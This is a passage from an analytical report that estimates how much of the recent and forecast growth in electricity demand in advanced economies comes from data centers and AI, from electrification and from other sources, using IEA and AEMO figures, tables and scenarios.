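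Weak industry is the main reason it could still be right. AEMO estimates that slow recovery at large industrial sites could reduce consumption by up to 1.4 TWh a year, weaker economic growth by 1.8 TWh and more cautious households by up to 2 TWh. If all three happened, they would offset about half of the growth from data centers. Higher fuel prices could speed up electrification, but AEMO expects this to add only about 1.6 TWh a year in the near term.

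Weather was probably a minor cause of the rise in 2025. Heating and cooling account for a fairly small share of Australia's yearly consumption, according to AEMO, although they largely determine the peaks. But growth of just over 1% is only about 2 TWh on this grid, and data centers may have accounted for around half of it. A slightly hotter summer or colder winter could explain the other half, and the IEA gives no weather-corrected figure.

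Data centers' share of Australia's electricity demand growth over ten years depends on whether demand includes the rooftop solar power that owners use themselves. More than a third of Australian households have solar panels, and AEMO expects homes to take 25% less electricity from the grid by 2035–36, even as they use more in total.

| AEMO's central scenario, TWh | 2025–26 | 2035–36 | Increase | Data centers' share of increase |
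|---|---|---|---|---|
| All electricity that customers use | 204.2 | 308.4 | 104.2 | 28% |
| Electricity from the grid only | 175.7 | 249.4 | 73.7 | 39% |

Data centers add the same 29 TWh in both rows. The first row better matches the IEA's figures, which include solar power that owners use themselves. Without further efficiency gains, customers would use another 24 TWh in 2035–36, and data centers would account for 23% of the larger increase.

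By 2035–36, electrification adds more to demand than data centers do. AEMO expects electric vehicles to account for 7% of grid consumption that year, or about 18 TWh, and the electrification of businesses for 9%, or about 24 TWh. Nearly all of this is new demand. Homes that switch from gas add another 4 TWh, which brings the total to 46 TWh, or 44% of the increase in all electricity use.

The electrification forecast is less certain than the data center forecast for the next few years. Sales of battery-electric cars have been lower than AEMO projected because more buyers chose hybrids, and developers have delayed or canceled many hydrogen projects. Electricity demand growth in Australia could therefore depend mostly on data centers until about 2030 and on electrification after that.

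## How much of the whole revival comes from each source

Data centers account for about a quarter of the growth in electricity demand that the IEA expects in advanced economies between 2025 and 2030. Electrification probably accounts for between a fifth and two-fifths. Other growth, after efficiency savings, makes up the rest and is likely the largest of the three. The data center estimate is the firmest because the agency publishes figures for data centers by region, while its figures for most other uses appear only in charts.

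### The total

The IEA expects world demand to grow by 5,395 TWh between 2025 and 2030. Advanced economies account for a fifth of that growth, or about 1,080 TWh. Adding up the individual countries' growth gives nearly the same total.

| Growth in demand, 2025–2030 | TWh |
|---|---|
| United States | 426 |
| European Union | 295 |
| Japan | about 55 |
| Canada | about 41 |
| Korea | about 40 |
| Australia | about 15 |
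| Rest of Europe | up to 124 |
| Mexico | about 30 |
| Total | about 1,030 |

The figure for the rest of Europe is the continent's growth minus the EU's. It is slightly too high because it includes Ukraine and a few other countries that aren't advanced economies. The figures for individual countries outside the EU and the United States come from applying the agency's growth rates to approximate current demand. The total is 19% of world growth, but it leaves out Chile, Colombia, Israel and New Zealand, so a fifth looks about right. An error of one percentage point would change the total by 54 TWh.

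A third of the growth comes from outside the United States and the EU, and some of it is not a revival. Mexico's demand, for example, grew by an average of 3.4% a year from 2018 to 2025, and the IEA expects growth to slow to 1.9% a year.

### Data centers

Adding half of US growth (213 TWh), just over 45 TWh for Europe and about 15 TWh for Japan gives roughly 273 TWh, or 25% of 1,080 TWh. However, the US figure covers five years from 2025, while the other two cover six years from 2024, and the total excludes Korea, Canada and Australia.

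Newer figures fix most of this problem. *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (Spencer and Singh, 2026), the IEA's April 2026 report on data centers, gives consumption by region for each year needed.

| Data center use, TWh | 2024 | 2025 | 2030 | Increase, 2025–2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 183 | 224 | 426 | 202 |
| Canada and Mexico | 4 | 5 | 8 | 3 |
| Europe | 68 | 72 | 114 | 42 |
| Asia Pacific without China | 48 | 56 | 101 | 45 |

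The last row includes Japan, Korea and Australia, but also India and Southeast Asia. Data centers in advanced economies therefore add between 247 TWh (excluding the row) and 292 TWh (including it), which is 23–27% of total growth. The calculations below use 270 TWh, or 25%.

These figures may be too low for some countries. The Canada Energy Regulator's baseline projection is that Canadian data centers will add as much as 13 TWh, compared with the 3 TWh used here for Canada and Mexico together. Using the regulator's figure would raise the overall share by less than one percentage point.

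In April 2025 the IEA said that data centers would drive "more than 20%" of demand growth in advanced economies by 2030. It projected then that data centers would add about 300 TWh in the United States, Europe and Japan between 2024 and 2030. The newer demand forecast implies total growth of about 1,240 TWh over the same six years, including the 162 TWh added in 2025. Data centers would therefore account for about 24% of the growth, which is consistent with the IEA's statement.

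The agreement between the two data center figures is only weak evidence for them, because both come from the same kind of model. News reports such as one by S&P Global (2025) repeat the claim without making a separate estimate. TechInformed also reports the agency's finding that data centers account for about 5% of demand growth in emerging economies and a tenth worldwide, less than industrial motors, air conditioning or electric vehicles.

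The United States accounts for about 75% of advanced economies' data center growth but 39% of their total demand growth. In the other advanced economies combined, data centers add roughly 68 TWh of the 654 TWh increase, or about a tenth.

Spencer and Singh also give world totals for 2030 in alternative cases. If advanced economies' data centers grew in proportion to the world's, and other demand stayed the same, their share of growth would change as follows:

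| Case | World data center use in 2030, TWh | Share of growth in advanced economies |
|---|---|---|
| Lift-Off | 1,008 | 27% |
| Base | 945 | 25% |
| High Efficiency | 868 | 22% |
| Headwinds | 833 | 20% |

AI's share is smaller than that of data centers as a whole, since data centers also store files, run websites and process payments. Worldwide, AI-focused data centers account for about two-thirds of the expected growth in data centers' electricity use. If the same ratio holds in advanced economies, AI would account for about 17% of their demand growth.

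### Electrification

The IEA gives approximate figures for EU transport and industry but none for electric vehicles or heat pumps in the United States, so calculating any total requires assumptions.

| Added demand from electrification, 2025–2030, TWh | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| US electric vehicles | 30 | 60 |
| US heat pumps | 0 | 30 |
| US industry | 0 | 20 |
| EU transport | 100 | 100 |
| EU heat pumps | 20 | 40 |
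| EU industry | 10 | 25 |
| Other advanced economies | 70 | 160 |
| Total | 230 | 435 |
| Share of growth | 21% | 40% |

The US vehicle figures are based on electric cars making up 10% or 20% of sales, which would add 8 or 16 million electric cars. The high figure for US heat pumps is based on nearly two million homes a year switching from fuel. The low figure is zero because savings from replacing electric heaters could cancel the increase in electricity demand. The EU heat pump figures use one or two million homes switching each year.

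Growth in industrial demand is harder to divide. The agency links it to new factories in the United States and to a recovery in production in Europe. Neither is electrification in the narrow sense, so the table counts at most half of the EU's 50 TWh, and only a little of the US growth, as electrification.

The figures for other countries are the least reliable. They are based on an assumed range of 20% to 45% for electrification's share of growth there. The upper figure comes from Australia, where the grid operator's ten-year forecast implies a share of 44%.

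Subtracting data centers and electrification leaves 375 to 580 TWh, or 35–54% of the total growth. This remainder includes air conditioning, appliances, new factories, recovering European industry and ordinary economic growth in countries such as Mexico and Türkiye, minus all efficiency savings.

The table uses the agency's forecast even where it looks optimistic. If EU transport added only 70 TWh, electrification would add 200 to 405 TWh, and total growth would also be 30 TWh lower.

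### How the countries compare

| Place and period | Data centers' share of growth | Electrification's share of growth |
|---|---|---|
| Ireland, 2015–2025 | 77% | Not metered separately |
| United States, 2025–2030 | 47% | 7–26% |
| Canada, 2025–2030 | up to 32% | No estimate |
| Australia, 2025–26 to 2035–36 | 28% | 44% |
| Japan, 2025–2030 | 20–40% | No estimate |
| European Union, 2025–2030 | up to 14% | 44–56% |

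Only the Irish data center figure comes from meters. The EU figure is an upper limit because it counts all of Europe's data center growth. Korea has no published breakdown.

Data centers account for a larger share of demand growth in the United States than in the EU for two reasons. American data centers add more relative to the size of the country's power system, equal to 4.8% of 2025 demand over five years, compared with at most 1.7% in the EU. The forecast also has all other demand growing by only 5% in the United States, compared with 10% in the EU. If other EU demand also grew by 5%, the same growth in data centers would account for 24% of the EU's total demand growth instead of 14%.

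Growth from sources other than data centers is the more doubtful part of the European forecast. If factories don't recover and electric car sales slow, demand will grow less and data centers will account for a larger share of the growth.

### Growth without data centers

If American data centers used no more electricity in 2030 than in 2025, and nothing else changed, US demand would rise by 224 TWh instead of 426 TWh, or 1.0% a year instead of 1.9%. That would still be faster than the average for the decade before 2025. The IEA says US growth of about 2% in 2025 was more than three times that average, so the average was below 0.7%.

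The comparison is a little unfair because the average for the past decade includes data centers. At 0.7% a year, US demand rose by at most 280 TWh between 2014 and 2024. By Berkeley Lab's estimates, data centers added about 130 TWh of that, which leaves no more than 15 TWh a year for everything else. In the forecast, everything else adds 45 TWh a year, three times as much.

This acceleration may not have begun yet. Between 2022 and 2025, US electricity sales rose by 131 TWh and data center use by roughly 90 TWh, so other demand grew by about 14 TWh a year, nearly the same pace as before. Other demand grew much faster in 2024, but largely because household use recovered after mild weather in 2023. The US revival up to 2025 therefore depended heavily on data centers, and the claim that demand would grow strongly without them is mostly a forecast.

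Without data center growth, electricity demand in advanced economies as a group would still grow by 810 TWh over five years, or 1.5% a year. That is 162 TWh a year, as much as these countries added from all sources in 2025 and more than four times their average annual increase over the past decade.

Data centers are still important, even though demand would grow without them. The same is true of almost any single cause. Without the 100 TWh from transport, for example, EU demand would still grow by 1.5% a year. The 202 TWh from American data centers is equivalent to a steady load of 23 GW, which needs power plants and lines whether or not other demand is growing.

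The location and speed of demand growth also affect how hard it is to serve. The IEA points out that data centers, unlike electric vehicles, concentrate in particular places, and that a company can have one running in two to three years, while grids and power plants usually take longer. Growth of 1.9% a year would be easier to serve if it were spread evenly across the United States than if it were concentrated in northern Virginia, central Ohio and Texas.

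The counterfactual also assumes that other users would behave the same way without data centers, which is probably wrong. Factories waiting for transformers and grid connections might get them sooner, and other customers might use more electricity in places where data centers now push up prices. But companies would build fewer chip factories, so total demand from other users could be higher or lower.

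### Electricity's share of final energy

Electricity's share of all the energy that consumers use has not grown in most advanced economies, which suggests that electrification has not yet been a major cause of demand growth. In the United States, the EU, Australia and New Zealand, the share has hardly moved from a little over 20%, according to the IEA. In Japan it has stayed between 25% and 30%. By contrast, China's share has doubled since 2005 and passed 27% in 2025.

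This is good evidence that electrification was slow on balance over the past 15 years, though more efficient lamps, motors and appliances lowered electricity use at the same time and could have hidden some switching from fuels. The measure is also too coarse to detect a recent change. For example, the 1.88 million battery-electric cars registered in the EU in 2025 use about 6 TWh a year and displace perhaps three times as much energy in gasoline and diesel. That raises electricity's share of EU final energy by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

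By 2030 the change should be visible. Suppose electricity now supplies 21% of final energy in both economies, each TWh of electrification displaces 3 TWh of fuel, and fuel use otherwise stays constant. With the growth in demand that the agency forecasts, electricity's share in 2030 would be:

| Electricity's share of final energy in 2030 | No electrification | With electrification |
|---|---|---|
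| European Union (150 TWh of electrification) | 22.9% | 23.8% |
| United States (30 to 110 TWh) | 22.6% | 22.7–23.0% |

If electricity's share of final energy consumption is still close to 21% in 2030, that would count against the whole forecast. A rise would be less conclusive, especially in the United States, where most of it would occur even without electrification. Falling sales of gasoline and heating fuel would be better evidence of electrification.

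### Years, savings and cooling

The choice of period changes each source's estimated share more than most of the assumptions above. Spencer and Singh's figures also cover 2023 to 2025, so we can use the same calculation for growth that has already happened.

| Advanced economies | Data center growth, TWh | Total growth, TWh | Data centers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 31–35 | 196 | 16–18% |
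| 2025 | 46–54 | 162 | 28–33% |
| 2024 and 2025 together | 77–89 | 358 | 22–25% |
| 2025 to 2030 | 247–292 | 1,080 | 23–27% |

Data centers' share of demand growth nearly doubled from 2024 to 2025, because they added more demand and everything else added less. Their share over the two years combined is almost the same as in the forecast.

Data centers' share of growth is much higher over a longer period. Advanced economies accounted for around 5% of world growth over the past decade, or about 350 TWh. American data centers alone added some 160 TWh in roughly that time, so with Europe and Japan included, data centers probably account for more than half of the increase. This estimate combines several sources and depends on a rounded 5%. The share is high because falling use elsewhere kept the total increase small, as in Ireland, where data centers once accounted for over 100% of growth.

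Adding back efficiency savings has the opposite effect. If savings continue at about 130 TWh a year, the rate the agency's older figures imply for the 2010s, gross additions between 2025 and 2030 are 1,730 TWh instead of 1,080 TWh.

| Share of growth, 2025–2030 | After savings | Before savings |
|---|---|---|
| Data centers | 25% | 16% |
| Electrification | 21–40% | 13–25% |
| Other growth | 35–54% | 59–71% |

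The first column compares what each source adds with the increase the power system has to meet. The second column is better for explaining where new demand comes from, but it relies on a savings rate that may have fallen since.

Air conditioning counts as other growth here, but the looser meaning of "electrification" would include it. The IEA publishes no figure for cooling in advanced economies, but if cooling added 100 TWh by 2030, counting it as electrification would raise electrification's share of growth from 21–40% to 31–50%. Many heat pumps also cool homes in summer, so even a strict definition requires splitting their electricity use between heating and cooling.

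Data centers' 47% share of US growth includes the electricity used to cool them. There is little reason to exclude it, since the cooling would not exist without the servers. Of the 202 TWh that American data centers add, computing equipment uses 172 TWh, and cooling, power losses and lighting use the other 30 TWh. Counting only the equipment would lower the share to 40%.

### Mostly AI, or mostly everything else

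Recent US growth supports the view that the revival is mostly due to AI. Data centers accounted for about half of the growth in US electricity demand in 2025 and perhaps 70% since 2022. Fatih Birol, the IEA's head, has linked rising demand in advanced economies to data centers and AI, according to Argus Media. He compared the $580 billion that companies were expected to invest in data centers in 2025 with $540 billion for oil supply. But investment figures exaggerate data centers' effect on electricity demand, because an advanced AI data center costs five to ten times as much per kilowatt as a nuclear plant.

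A stronger argument is that companies are already paying for the data centers in the forecast, while much of the other growth depends on changes that have barely begun. The table progressively reduces growth from all other sources, then adds more data centers, with each row keeping the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Assumption | Total growth, TWh | Data centers' share |
|---|---|---|
| Agency's forecast | 1,080 | 25% |
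| Other US demand grows at its pace of the past decade | 931 | 29% |
| EU demand grows by 1.7% a year | 851 | 32% |
| Other demand elsewhere grows half as much | 685 | 39% |
| US data centers add 300 TWh instead of 202 TWh | 783 | 47% |

Even with all four changes, data centers account for slightly less than half. Reaching a majority requires counting indirect effects, such as chip factories or faster economic growth. Spencer and Singh estimate that if AI raised world GDP by 1.3–3.8% by 2035, energy demand would be 6 to 19 exajoules higher, compared with about 4 exajoules used by data centers themselves that year. But this estimate is exploratory, covers all forms of energy and is for 2035 rather than 2030. Spencer and Singh also estimate that existing uses of AI could save more than 13 exajoules if companies adopted them widely.

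The case that most of the revival comes from sources other than data centers needs fewer assumptions. By the IEA's figures, three-quarters of the growth to 2030 comes from these other sources, and outside the United States nine-tenths does. Recent forecasts also support this case slightly. The IEA's *Electricity Mid-Year Update 2026* (2026) forecasts growth of close to 2% in the United States in 2026, or about 85 TWh, slightly less than in 2025. It forecasts that EU growth will double to about 50 TWh, mainly because of electrification and the weather. The acceleration in 2026 is therefore in Europe, where data centers add little.

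The weakness of this case is that it groups cars, heat pumps, air conditioners, factories and population growth together as "everything else", and the size of that group depends on how much efficiency gains reduce demand. Data centers look much more important when compared with individual uses. In the United States and the EU, they add a combined 244 TWh by 2030, compared with 130 to 160 TWh from EU transport and US electric vehicles. Data centers are probably the largest single source of growth in advanced economies, even though they account for only about a quarter of it.
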